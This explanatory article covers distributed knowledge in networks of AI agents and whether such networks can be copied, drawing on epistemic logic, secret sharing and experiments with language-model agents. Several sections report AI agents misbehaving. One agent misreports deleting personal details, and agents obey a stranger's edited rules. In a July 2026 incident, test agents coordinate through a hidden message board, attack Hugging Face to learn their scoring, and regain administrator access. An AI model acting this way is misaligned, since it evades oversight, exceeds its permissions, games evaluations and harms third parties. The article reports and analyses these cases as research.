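# Knowledge spread across networks of AI agents, and whether it can be copied without the whole network

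## What does it mean for a network to know something that no single agent knows?

An AI agent is a running instance of an AI model that pursues a task using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and has its own permissions. Most current agents run on large language models, programs that learned to produce text from very large bodies of text. A model's weights are the numbers that define it, and they hold what it learned in training. An agent's context is what it has in view while it works, including its instructions, the files it has opened, and the messages it has received. A company can start a thousand agents on one set of weights. Those agents share everything the model learned in training but have different contexts.

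A network of agents, also called a multi-agent system, is a set of agents that affect one another through messages or shared files. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes an arrangement now common in software work, in which a lead agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, assigns parts of a project to other agents that research, debug and build in parallel. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of agents that survey scientific literature and design experiments, and predicts that personal assistants will schedule meetings and negotiate purchases with one another for their users.

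If one agent in a network has read half of the evidence on a question and another agent has read the other half, the network may hold an answer that neither agent has. This complicates distillation, a standard way to copy what an AI system can do by training one model (the student) on the outputs of another model or system (the teacher). What the student has to learn is in one place when the teacher is a single model, but it is less obvious what there is to copy from a network, and the answer depends on what it means for a network to know something.

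### Distributed knowledge

Computer scientists faced this problem decades ago with ordinary processors that exchange messages. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gave a definition that logicians still use. Informally, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything each member knows would know that fact.

An agent's view at a given moment depends only on the information it started with and the events it has observed since. Usually many different situations fit that view, and the agent knows a fact if the fact holds in all of them. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact holds in every situation that fits the views of all its members.

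For example, one agent has read a program's release notes, which warn that version 5 corrupts backups. It therefore knows "if p then q", where p is "the server runs version 5" and q is "the backups are corrupt". A second agent has read the server's log and knows p. Since p and q can each be true or false, there are four possible situations.

| Server runs version 5 (p) | Backups corrupt (q) | Agent with the release notes | Agent with the log | Both together |
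|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | possible | possible | possible |
| yes | no | ruled out | possible | ruled out |
| no | yes | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| no | no | possible | ruled out | ruled out |

The agent with the release notes cannot rule out an older version with sound backups, and the agent with the log cannot rule out that version 5 is harmless. Only the first row is consistent with what both agents know, and q is true there, so the pair has distributed knowledge of q. The agents have not communicated, and neither needs to know that the other's information exists.

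Under this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its view, however long the derivation. An agent with an enormous number in its context therefore "knows" the number's prime factors, even if no computer could find them in a century. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that other interpretations of knowledge suit other purposes, including one in which a processor knows only what its database states explicitly. For language-model agents, then, distributed knowledge is best treated as an upper limit on what their combined information could yield. How much of it they can convey to one another in messages is a separate question.

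Under this definition, only true statements can be known, but language-model agents can easily have false statements in their contexts. If even one agent does, combining the agents' information may rule out the real situation, or every situation.

Different parts of a network can have the same distributed knowledge. *Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2021) gives a model with three agents in which no agent knows a certain fact but every pair jointly knows it. Suppose, for example, that one of four suspects is guilty, and each of three agents has cleared two of the innocent suspects, with a different innocent suspect missing from each agent's list. Any two agents could identify the culprit by combining their lists, and the third list would add nothing.

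Halpern and Moses use deadlock as an example. In a deadlock, program A might be waiting for program B, B for C, and C for A. Each program has a record only of its own wait, so the knowledge that all three are permanently stuck is distributed among them. A deadlock detector turns this into knowledge held by at least one part of the system, which Halpern and Moses call fact discovery.

Distributed knowledge is the weakest state in the hierarchy of group knowledge. Above it come "someone knows", "everyone knows", and finally common knowledge, in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The muddy children puzzle shows why the difference between the last two matters. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice doesn't know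 that Bob knows this, because if her forehead were clean, he would see no mud. Their father now announces to both that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is. Both say no. Alice can infer from Bob's "no" that he sees mud, which must be hers, and Bob infers the same about himself. When their father asks again, both say yes. Telling each child privately would not have helped, because each already knew that at least one was muddy and would not have learned that the other knew it too.

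So common knowledge depends on what the members know about one another, which distributed knowledge does not require. Halpern and Moses observe that if a set of processors knows only what a common memory contains, any distributed knowledge among them is also common knowledge, so all levels of the hierarchy are equivalent. A network of agents can have distributed knowledge beyond what its members individually know only to the extent that the members see different things.

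Averaging the agents' opinions is different from combining their information. Suppose the four situations in the table were equally likely at the start. The agent with the release notes has three possible situations left, and q is true in two of them, so it gives q a probability of 2/3. The agent with the log has two left and gives q a probability of 1/2. The average is 7/12, or about 58%, whereas their combined information makes q certain. No weighted average can exceed 2/3, because the probabilities leave out the evidence that produced them.

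Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, shows how little pure averaging can do over time. In one version of the model, every agent assigns a probability to each of K labels, and when two agents meet, the listener moves some fraction of the way toward the speaker's probabilities. Disagreement shrinks on average, but the group's mean opinion doesn't tend to move in any particular direction. If every agent starts with probability 1/K on each label, the group stays undecided forever.

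Actual agents can send reasons along with their opinions, so they may do better. El and colleagues simulated 9,600 groups of language-model agents, usually 32 to a group, over eight rounds of messages, each stating a position and one reason for it. On competition mathematics problems with two possible answers, wrong majorities became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong. On political statements, the same procedure often moved groups toward the political right. Exchanging reasons can therefore shift a group's opinion whether or not there is a correct answer to find. Even the gain in mathematics is not distributed knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense. The exchange improved the group's reasoning, but every agent already had the whole problem in its context, along with a worked solution to a different one, so the answer followed from the information each agent had on its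 own.

### Splitting a secret

In the backup example, each agent's piece was informative by itself, but cryptographers can split a secret so that neither piece is. To split the four-bit key 1011, they can give one agent four random bits, say 0110, and the other agent 1101. The two shares combine by bitwise exclusive-or, which writes 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Here the shares differ in every place but the second, which gives 1011. Cutting the key in half, with 10 for one agent and 11 for the other, would be less secure because each agent would have only four keys left to try instead of sixteen.

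An agent that holds only 0110 has learned nothing about the key. Each of the 16 possible keys would result from exactly one second share, and whoever split the key chose the first share without regard to the key, so all 16 keys remain equally likely. The same is true for an agent that holds only 1101. The two agents together have distributed knowledge of the key, even though neither alone can rule out any of the 16 possibilities.

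If either agent disappears, though, the key is lost. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) removed that weakness. It starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Doing this mechanically takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's scheme instead uses arithmetic to split a secret into any number of shares, n, with any threshold, k. Any k shares recover the secret, and k − 1 or fewer leave all its possible values equally likely.

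The scheme relies on the fact that k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. The person who splits the secret makes it the value of such a polynomial at zero, picks the other coefficients at random, and hands out the values at 1, 2, 3 and so on. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

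The binary key 1011, or 11 in decimal, can be shared among three agents so that any two can recover it. Working modulo the prime 17, we choose a line with a random slope that equals 11 at x = 0, say 11 + 5x. The agents' shares are its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 16, 4 and 9. The first two agents can subtract 16 from 4 to find the slope, −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Subtracting 5 from 16 then gives the key, 11. The first agent alone has one point, and exactly one line passes through it for each possible key from 0 to 16, so it learns nothing about the key.

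Giving everyone a copy of the secret is a simpler way to protect against loss, but Shamir objects that each extra copy gives a thief or a traitor another place to get at it. If any six of eleven shares are enough to recover the secret, the scientists can lose any five and still recover it, while a spy who obtains five of the remaining six learns nothing about the secret.

Much of what a network of agents knows is nevertheless of the copied kind. Agents on identical weights all hold the grammar of English and the syntax of the programming languages in their training data. Such knowledge is redundant: every member holds it, it survives the removal of all agents but one, and whoever copies one agent has all of it. In Shamir's terms it has a threshold of one. (When k is 1 the polynomial is a constant, and each share is simply the secret.)

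The facts that agents pick up in ordinary work probably fall in between. They resemble the lists of suspects because nobody designed the pieces to be useless on their own. One agent's piece narrows the possibilities without giving the answer. Secret sharing is the extreme case, and it proves that a group can hold a fact that no single member has any information about.

### Skills and habits

Networks can also have skills and habits that their members lack, and the definition of distributed knowledge fits neither of these well.

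A skill of this kind is a joint capability, meaning that the network can do a task that none of its agents can do alone with the same resources. The condition about resources excludes cases where the network is only faster, as when a lead agent and five helpers finish a software project in an afternoon that one agent could have finished by working six times as long. Joint capability also can't be reduced to distributed facts, because an agent can have all the information a task requires and still be unable to do it. For example, a single agent may fail to find a proof that a network finds, even though the proof follows from the problem statement in the agent's context.

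A habit is a regular pattern in a group's behaviour that nobody told it to adopt, such as a shared name for something. The best evidence that language-model agents form habits as a group comes from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Groups of 24 agents, all running the same model, played a naming game. At each step, two agents paired at random each chose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's context contained both players' choices and the scores from its last five encounters. The prompt described a two-player game without mentioning a group. The researchers reshuffled the list for every agent at every encounter so that a letter's position could not favour it. They ran the game with three of Meta's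 Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With ten letters on the list, groups on all four models came to use a single letter. That letter varied from run to run, but groups settled on some letters much more often than others, partly because agents on two of the Llama models favoured certain letters from their first move. The version with only two letters, Q and M, is a cleaner test because the first choices of agents on all four models were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. The groups still leaned toward one letter.

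Llama 3.1 agents began to lean toward M after two encounters. With an empty memory, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time over 10,000 trials. After one encounter the figure was 48.7%, and after two it was 56.3%. The lean then grows, because the more often agents choose M, the more often other agents score points with it. It comes from how the model responds to particular histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. If the two letters were swapped throughout that history, an agent that treated them alike would choose Q 84.8% of the time, but Llama 3.1 agents chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

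Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that any of this is spontaneous. The literature on such games is probably in the models' training data, so the agents may be reproducing outcomes described there. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the rules reminded them of. Most of the models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, which is to repeat the same choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

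*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) responds that the models took the game to be between two players. If every agent had stuck to the first letter that worked for it, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. The critique weakens the claim that agents invented the idea of converging. It weakens the claim of a collective bias much less, because nothing in the literature on coordination games favours M over Q. Some Llama 3.1 groups even abandoned a letter that all their members were already using and switched to the stronger one, although no textbook strategy would recommend switching.

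*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) later found the effect more widely when it tested four models on eleven pairs of words that were more consequential than letters. Interaction sometimes strengthened single agents' existing preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. For instance, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay". Agents on all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his" when tested alone, but groups on two of the models settled on "her" and groups on the other two settled on "his".

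One run of such a game proves little, however, because Tanaka found that a group can agree on a label through luck alone. A habit belongs to the network only if it returns when the network is run again. Agents in the naming game say one word, drawn more or less at random, rather than sharing their full probabilities as they would under pure averaging. The next agent treats that word as evidence, so an arbitrary early choice can spread until everyone has adopted it. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, groups of 8 agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" settled on different words in different runs, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

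Whether such a habit is really absent from a single agent depends on how one tests the agent. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Their decisions depended on the number of contacts as well as the proportion who had shared the post. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while one that saw 20 of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. After measuring one agent's response to every such combination, Baumann and Starnini could predict quite closely how far a post would spread through the network, including the point at which it took off. Their agents ran on one small model, had no memory and gave yes-or-no answers,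 which makes prediction easier than it would be for agents working on a long project.

Flint and colleagues relied on the same property in the naming game. They recorded how likely one model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those records to simulate large populations without running the model again. The results agreed closely with those of groups of actual agents. A group habit of this sort is therefore much easier to uncover by testing one agent than a split key is. Testing an agent that holds 0110 will never reveal 1011. An agent from the naming game looks neutral when its memory is empty, but someone who tests it on enough different histories and knows the rules by which the agents meet can work out what the group will do.

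## Where is the knowledge kept, and what would a full copy have to include?

The agents in the naming game kept their convention in their contexts, as a record of recent encounters. If someone copied only the weights and started a new group with empty memories, the agents would still favor certain letters, because that preference comes from the weights. But they would have to agree on a letter again, and might settle on a different one.

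*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts. The model produces reasoning and decisions. The artifacts are reusable items outside the model, such as memories, skill descriptions and programs. The harness is the software that runs the agent. It assembles the context, calls the tools, and controls checking, retries and recovery. The survey counts all three parts as the agent because, in studies it cites, agents with the same model behaved quite differently under a different harness.

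It helps to divide a network more finely. Each agent has its own context, and the agents may also have a shared store, meaning anything outside them that they read and write in common, such as a message board, a code repository or a memory file. The network also depends on other parties' services and people.

| Place | Can it be copied exactly? | Who can reach it? | What is lost without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
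| Weights | Yes | The developer, or everyone if the developer publishes them | General knowledge, trained skills and habits |
| Each agent's context | Yes, if someone has saved it | The agent, its operator and often the model's provider | Findings the agent has not shared, and work in progress |
| Shared store | Yes, apart from material it only links to | Every agent with access, and whoever runs the server | Pooled findings and written conventions |
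| Tools and skill files | Yes, though they may not work on another machine | The agent and its operator | The means to act on what the agents know |
| Rules that route work | Yes, if someone has written them down | Whoever runs the network; an agent may see only its own part | The division of labour |
| Outside services and people | No | Anyone they agree to deal with | Access, fresh information, approval and help |

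### What each place holds

Weights are files, so they can be copied exactly, but often very few people have access to them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a company that builds its network on Claude or GPT only rents access. It can still duplicate its own network by renting more of the same model, as long as the provider offers it. Someone who copies everything except the weights has to use a different model, which may respond differently to the same instructions.

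An agent's context is mostly text, so a second instance of the same model with the same text in view is in the same position as the first. Copying an agent's saved files is not enough, though, because the context can contain things that the files don't. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server. Under pressure from one researcher, an agent called Ash removed names and other personal details from its memory files and told him that the record was gone, but the whole conversation was still in its context. A copy of Ash's context at that moment would have included details that were missing from its files.

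A shared store is usually the easiest place to copy from because its contents are already in a form that other agents can read. But it may contain only a pointer to the knowledge. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, Ash's memory file linked to a "constitution" on a public website, where a researcher who was not Ash's owner could edit it. When the researcher added rules to the document, Ash followed them and even removed people from the chat server. An exact copy of the memory file would have contained the link but not the rules, and the same researcher could still have influenced an agent running on that copy.

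A lot depends on tool and skill files, though they often look trivial. Shapira and colleagues' agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent's persona, operating instructions and notes on tools in text files and inserts them into the model's context at every turn. It stores long-term memory in other text files. In one test, someone posing as an agent's owner persuaded the agent to delete all these files. The agent lost its memories, tool settings and persona, although the model's weights were unchanged.

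Routing rules determine which agent gets which job and who sees the result. In a designed network, they may fill only a few pages of code and instructions. They matter even when every agent keeps all its information. A copy of the two agents in the backup example would have the same distributed knowledge as the original pair. But if the original network had a rule that sent both findings to a third agent, and the copier left out that rule, the findings might never be put together.

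Outside services and people are the only entry in the table that a copier cannot duplicate at all. Records of a search engine's past answers and a manager's past approvals don't provide future answers or approval of anything new.

### One set of weights or many

Two agents running on identical weights can differ only in what surrounds the model: the text in their contexts, their tools and permissions, and their roles. A role is usually some instructions in the context and a position in the routing rules. Their outputs also differ by chance, because a language model normally picks each piece of text at random from a range of likely ones. If two such agents swapped contexts, tools, permissions and roles, each could carry on with the other's job.

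A copier therefore needs to copy the weights only once, however many agents there are. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and each of 1,000 agents has a million tokens in its context. (A token is a short piece of text, about four characters long in English.) The weights take up a terabyte, and the 1,000 contexts together take up about four gigabytes, or 0.4% as much.

If the agents regularly post what they find, a copier may not need their contexts. New instances of the model could read the shared store and continue from there, missing only what the original agents had seen or worked out but not yet written down. How much this loss matters depends on the network. In a software project where every agent saves its code to a common repository, the copier might lose an afternoon's work. But if a key is split between two agents, and each keeps its share in its own context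 and posts nothing, the copier can learn nothing about the key from the weights and the store.

A network of agents on different models does not reduce in this way. Copying ten agents that run on ten models requires ten sets of weights, possibly from ten developers, and a skill that one model learned in training may be absent from the other nine. Separate owners create a similar obstacle, even when all the agents share the same weights. If personal assistants negotiate purchases for their users, as El and colleagues expect, each assistant's context contains its own user's budget and preferences, so copying the network would mean obtaining private information from every user.

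### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents formed a network that nobody had designed, with much of its knowledge stored outside the agents themselves. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software flaws they are given, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the transcripts of about 1,300 agents and a copy of the agents' main message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

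About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the test would score them. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all of them shared a single set of weights.

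The board was in a package repository, a server from which the agents could install software. Agents could also create folders there and used the folders' names as messages. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the practice to May, when an agent in training could not find a file it needed and left a note in the repository asking for it. Other agents came across such notes and added their own.

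On July 4 heavy traffic from agents brought the repository down, and on July 6 OpenAI switched to a fresh one, which erased all the messages. Two days later the agents had a board again. The OpenAI leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the first board, or how much the agents' communication mattered, when they dealt with the outage. But according to OpenAI, an internal team had seen an agent use the board in late May, and staff who looked into an alert on June 27 recognised an improvised message board. Anderson's statement in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had cleared the first board without detecting it is therefore true of those leaders but not of everyone at the company.

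The board probably came back because the habit of making one was partly in the weights, so erasing the store removed the notes but not the tendency to write them. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during the research model's training, and that the training had reinforced this. On July 8, agents set up two boards about five hours apart. The agent that founded the second, which became the main one, did not know about the first. It still had to start with a request for help, because it had correctly concluded that its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

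About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget asked the founder for its notes. The founder posted a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. After reading there that the founder had already inspected one piece of source code, the newcomer decided it didn't need to check that code again. It later coordinated hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents they sampled at random had at some point received work that originated with it. The same task, a written summary and, by all appearances, much the same abilities were enough for the newcomer to take over without the founder's context.

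As the board grew, the agents organised it. The copy that Wijk and colleagues examined had about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of some 6,000 files, which agents had to split up because a folder name can hold so little. Among the ordinary messages between July 7 and July 13, about 37,000 shared information or ideas, 19,000 asked questions or made requests, 7,000 reported results and 4,000 coordinated work. By the evening of July 9 the list of top-level entries had reached 14 megabytes, and one agent created a personal mailbox so that replies to it would not get lost in the list. Nobody wrote to that mailbox, but five hours later another agent independently had the same idea. Its mailbox received messages, and other agents began to copy the arrangement. Over 19,000 messages eventually used mailboxes.

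The agents also developed rules about who could do what. One team depended on a shared file that only one agent was allowed to change. The file vanished and its owner did not reply. A teammate with its own copy looked up how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Other agents used the same rules carelessly. One gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and went ahead when no veto came. These rules were in the messages and in the agents' readiness to follow them, not programmed into a harness, so someone who copied only OpenAI's own software would have missed them.

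Some of the information on the board had never been in the context of the agent that obtained it. An agent stopped running when it submitted its work, so it could not see how the work was scored. Several agents tried to have information about the scoring posted to the board after they had stopped, and a few succeeded. Such a message is not part of the group's distributed knowledge until another agent reads it, but a copy of the board includes it as soon as it is posted.

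Messages also stayed on the board when agents that were still running lost their memory of recent events. This happened occasionally, when an agent's container, the isolated environment in which it worked, reset to an earlier state. One agent noticed messages it did not remember sending. Others seem to have started posting backups of their notes in case the same thing happened to them.

Even so, the store would have been hard to use by itself. Many messages were strings of abbreviations, and Wijk and colleagues had to trace them back to the agents that wrote and read them to work out what they meant. They left most of this work to AI agents, which made errors, so the finer details are less certain than the broad outline. The intended recipients often seemed to understand the messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar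 models working on similar tasks. If so, part of each message's meaning came from the models' weights. The investigators had the board and most of the transcripts, but OpenAI had withdrawn the main research model from use and they had no access to it, so they could not restart the network.

At around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The eleven agents they had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. The board and its contents were still there, but activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Stored knowledge is useful only while agents are running to read it. It is less clear that the network needed those eleven agents in particular, because many ordinary participants stopped with them and the attack had found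 little that helped with the scoring.

New agents could still use what earlier agents had left behind. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. Nineteen agents had published keys by the end of that day. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. That model had different later-stage training, so at least some of the stored knowledge was usable without the original weights.

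### Know-how that depends on its surroundings

Shapira and colleagues report a small case in which identical weights and written instructions were not enough. Two of their agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, each on its own rented server. Doug had learned to download research papers, with some help from people, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira.

Doug's first instructions were for a machine like its own, but Mira's server had no web browser. When Mira ran Doug's download command, it received a 1.9-kilobyte file containing a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated programs, instead of the paper. Doug had downloaded the same paper earlier that day without getting a CAPTCHA, and guessed that it had been lucky or that the website had not yet flagged its server. It suggested asking a person called Andy to share the file or trying another of the archive's web addresses,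 and sent the details of its browser set-up. The other address worked.

Doug's skill was spread over several of the places in the table. The command was text, which Mira could copy exactly. The browser was software on Doug's machine. Andy was a person, and the server's good standing, if that was the explanation, was decided by the website. Luo and colleagues define an agent's competence as the average score it earns over a range of tasks, in a particular environment and with a particular budget, so by their definition Doug's competence depended partly on things outside Doug.

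Researchers prompted this single exchange, so it is weak evidence of how often skills fail to transfer. It also shows that agents can repair a poor copy. Mira tested each suggestion and reported what went wrong, so Doug learned what it had left out. Someone who had stolen Doug's instruction files could not have asked Doug for the missing information.

### Copying a firm

Management researchers met the same problem in companies. Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, distinguish information, such as who knows what, from know-how, such as how to organise a research team. They argue that individuals hold knowledge but that it also exists in the regular ways members of a group cooperate. If it existed only in individuals, a firm could change its skills by replacing its staff, and they point out that hiring new workers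 does not do this.

Kogut and Zander wanted to explain why firms exist, and *Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm*, a critique in the same journal, argues that a theory of organisational knowledge cannot do that. The point about staff turnover doesn't depend on who is right. Something similar happened on the message board, where agents in the first wave signed their messages and later agents adopted the practice from them. However, a firm's ways of cooperating are often unwritten, whereas these agents could communicate only in writing.

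Kogut and Zander also identify a paradox. When a firm makes its technology easier to replicate so that it can grow, it also makes the technology easier for competitors to imitate. The same applies to a network with a good shared store, because clear notes that make a new agent useful within minutes would do the same for a competitor's agent.

*Imitation of Complex Strategies*, published by Jan Rivkin in 2000, gives a different explanation of why firms are hard to copy. It models a firm's strategy as N choices, where the value of each choice depends on K of the others. With 100 choices and K equal to zero, an imitator who gets one choice wrong affects the value of only that choice. If K is 9, the same mistake affects the value of ten choices on average, and if K is 99 it affects all 100. Small errors therefore do a lot of damage when the choices depend on each other, and Rivkin used this to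 explain why competitors fail to match some strategies that they can observe.

Copying errors add up quickly. Suppose a network has 100 interdependent elements, including prompts, tool settings and routing rules, and a copier has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The probability of a flawless copy is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 99.9% reliability it rises to about 90%. How much the errors matter depends on Rivkin's K. At 99% reliability a copy contains one mistake on average, and if the elements hardly affect one another, a copy with one mistake works almost as well as the original.

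In his 2025 essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a successful human firm cannot clone itself, because its employees' skills and working relationships cannot be duplicated. He argued that the owner of a company made up of AIs could copy all of it, including knowledge that nobody has put into words.

Patel is largely right when the owner has access to everything. Computers copy files with almost no errors and can check each copy against the original, so the 99% in the calculation is far too low. The owner doesn't need to know which of the 100 elements matter or how they interact, and can copy an unwritten habit by copying the weights and contexts that produce it. Rivkin's argument applies to an outsider who has to infer the elements one at a time. It doesn't apply if the outsider can instead train one model to do what the whole network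 does.

Even the owner has to copy the parts at the same moment. If one agent's context is an hour older than the shared store, the agent will find replies to questions it has no record of asking, much like the agent that found its own forgotten messages after a reset. Outside connections are harder to copy. A copy of Doug's entire disk would have given Mira the browser, but not the way the website treated Doug's server. Two copies of a network that use one email account will both answer the same messages unless someone gives the second copy its own account. After Hugging Face revoked its credentials on July 13, even exact copies of them no longer worked.

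## Can the agents bring together what they jointly know?

Under Halpern and Moses's definition, a group can have distributed knowledge of a fact before its members exchange any messages, but the members cannot always work out that fact by talking to each other. In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, the logicians van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer prove that what they call the principle of full communication sometimes fails. Under this principle, whatever a group has distributed knowledge of follows logically from statements that its members know and could tell one another. The three logicians thought group knowledge would be of questionable use when the principle fails.

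### Knowledge that agents have no words for

Van der Hoek and colleagues' counterexample has six possible situations. *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited* (Roelofsen, 2005) gives one with four. It has the same structure as a one-bit version of the split key. Let p be "the server is down". Agent 1 holds a random bit. Agent 2 holds a bit that differs from agent 1's if p is true and matches it if p is false.

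| Situation | Server is down (p) | Agent 1's bit | Agent 2's bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | 1 |
| B | yes | 1 | 0 |
| C | no | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | 1 | 1 |

Suppose A is the real situation. Agent 1 sees its 0 and cannot rule out C, and Agent 2 sees its 1 and cannot rule out D. Only A fits what both agents see, and p is true in A, so the pair has distributed knowledge of p.

If the agents could tell each other their bits, they would both know p at once. But suppose their language has no words for bits, only p, "not", "and", "agent 1 knows that" and "agent 2 knows that". Swapping every 0 and 1 in the table turns A into B and C into D, but changes nothing the agents can express. Any sentence that is true in A is therefore also true in B, and the same goes for C and D. Any sentence agent 1 knows to be true holds in both A and C, so it must hold in all four situations. The same is true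 for agent 2, because any sentence it knows to be true holds in both A and D. Neither agent can therefore tell the other anything that rules out a situation, and they never find out whether the server is down.

Van der Hoek and colleagues show that the principle holds if a model is both finite and distinguishing. A finite model has a limited number of situations. In a distinguishing model, for any two situations, some sentence is true in one and false in the other. The table is not distinguishing because no sentence separates A from B. When a model meets both conditions, an agent can describe any situation uniquely by joining the sentences that separate it from each of the others. The agent can then announce that the real situation is one of those it considers possible. Once every member has done this, only the situations that nobody can rule out are left, and whatever is true in all of those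 is distributed knowledge by definition.

The principle can also fail when every situation is distinguishable but there are infinitely many of them. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) gives an example that amounts to two agents, each with an endless list of yes-or-no entries. Both agents know that a fact r is true exactly when the lists match everywhere. If all the entries are "no", the agents have distributed knowledge of r. But however many entries they read out, the lists might still differ further on, and their language has no sentence meaning that the lists match everywhere.

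Language-model agents are in a better position because they have words for bits, their contexts are finite, and they can paste text from their contexts into messages. They are more likely to have trouble sharing what they learned in training, since a model may recognise something without being able to describe how it does so. Galimullin and Kuijer point out that agents might share information without sentences, for instance by merging their databases or neural networks. Roelofsen argues that both definitions of distributed knowledge have a place, depending on whether the agents can tell situations apart only by what they can express.

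### What sharing changes

Some distributed knowledge stops being true once the agents share it, even if they have words for everything. In the backup example, the sentence "the backups are corrupt and the agent with the release notes does not know it" is true before the agents talk. It follows from their combined information, so the pair has distributed knowledge of it. When the agent with the release notes learns from the other that the backups are corrupt, the second half of the sentence becomes false, so that agent can never know the whole sentence.

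In *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) use sentences of the form "p is true and agent 1 does not know it" to show that distributed knowledge is not simply what a group could learn by communicating. They suggest thinking of it as the knowledge of a third party who has access to every member's information. Someone who secretly read both agents' contexts could know that the backups were corrupt and that the first agent did not know this, and the sentence would stay true.

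Ågotnes and Wáng introduce an operation called resolution to describe what the members themselves know after sharing. If any member of the group can rule out a situation, resolution removes it from the situations that every member considers possible, so all members then have the same view. They prove that a fact can become common knowledge in this way exactly when the group already had distributed knowledge that the fact would be true after the sharing. This condition always holds when the group has distributed knowledge of a plain fact about the world, such as the state of the backups, but it may fail for claims about what the members don't know.

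Who talks to whom also matters. In the example of three agents with lists of cleared suspects, the third agent still doesn't know the culprit after the other two share their lists. Baltag and Smets point out that in such a case an exchange within one pair cannot give all three common knowledge. The order of exchanges can matter too. If agents 1 and 2 share everything and then agents 2 and 3 do, agents 2 and 3 end up with all the information, but agent 1 never learns what agent 3 knew.

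Galimullin and Kuijer compare twelve definitions of distributed knowledge to see how much such details matter. The definitions differ in whether agents share sentences or exchange information directly, how much each agent can say, whether the agents speak simultaneously or in turn, and whether one agent or all of them must learn the fact. Several are equivalent, leaving five distinct kinds. If each agent contributes one sentence of any length, the order of speaking and the number of agents who must learn the fact make no difference. For example, an agent that would have waited to hear p before announcing q can say "if p, then q" at the start. The other distinctions among the sentence-based definitions appear only when agents can make infinitely many statements. So agents that send finite messages are limited mainly by whether they can put what they know into words.

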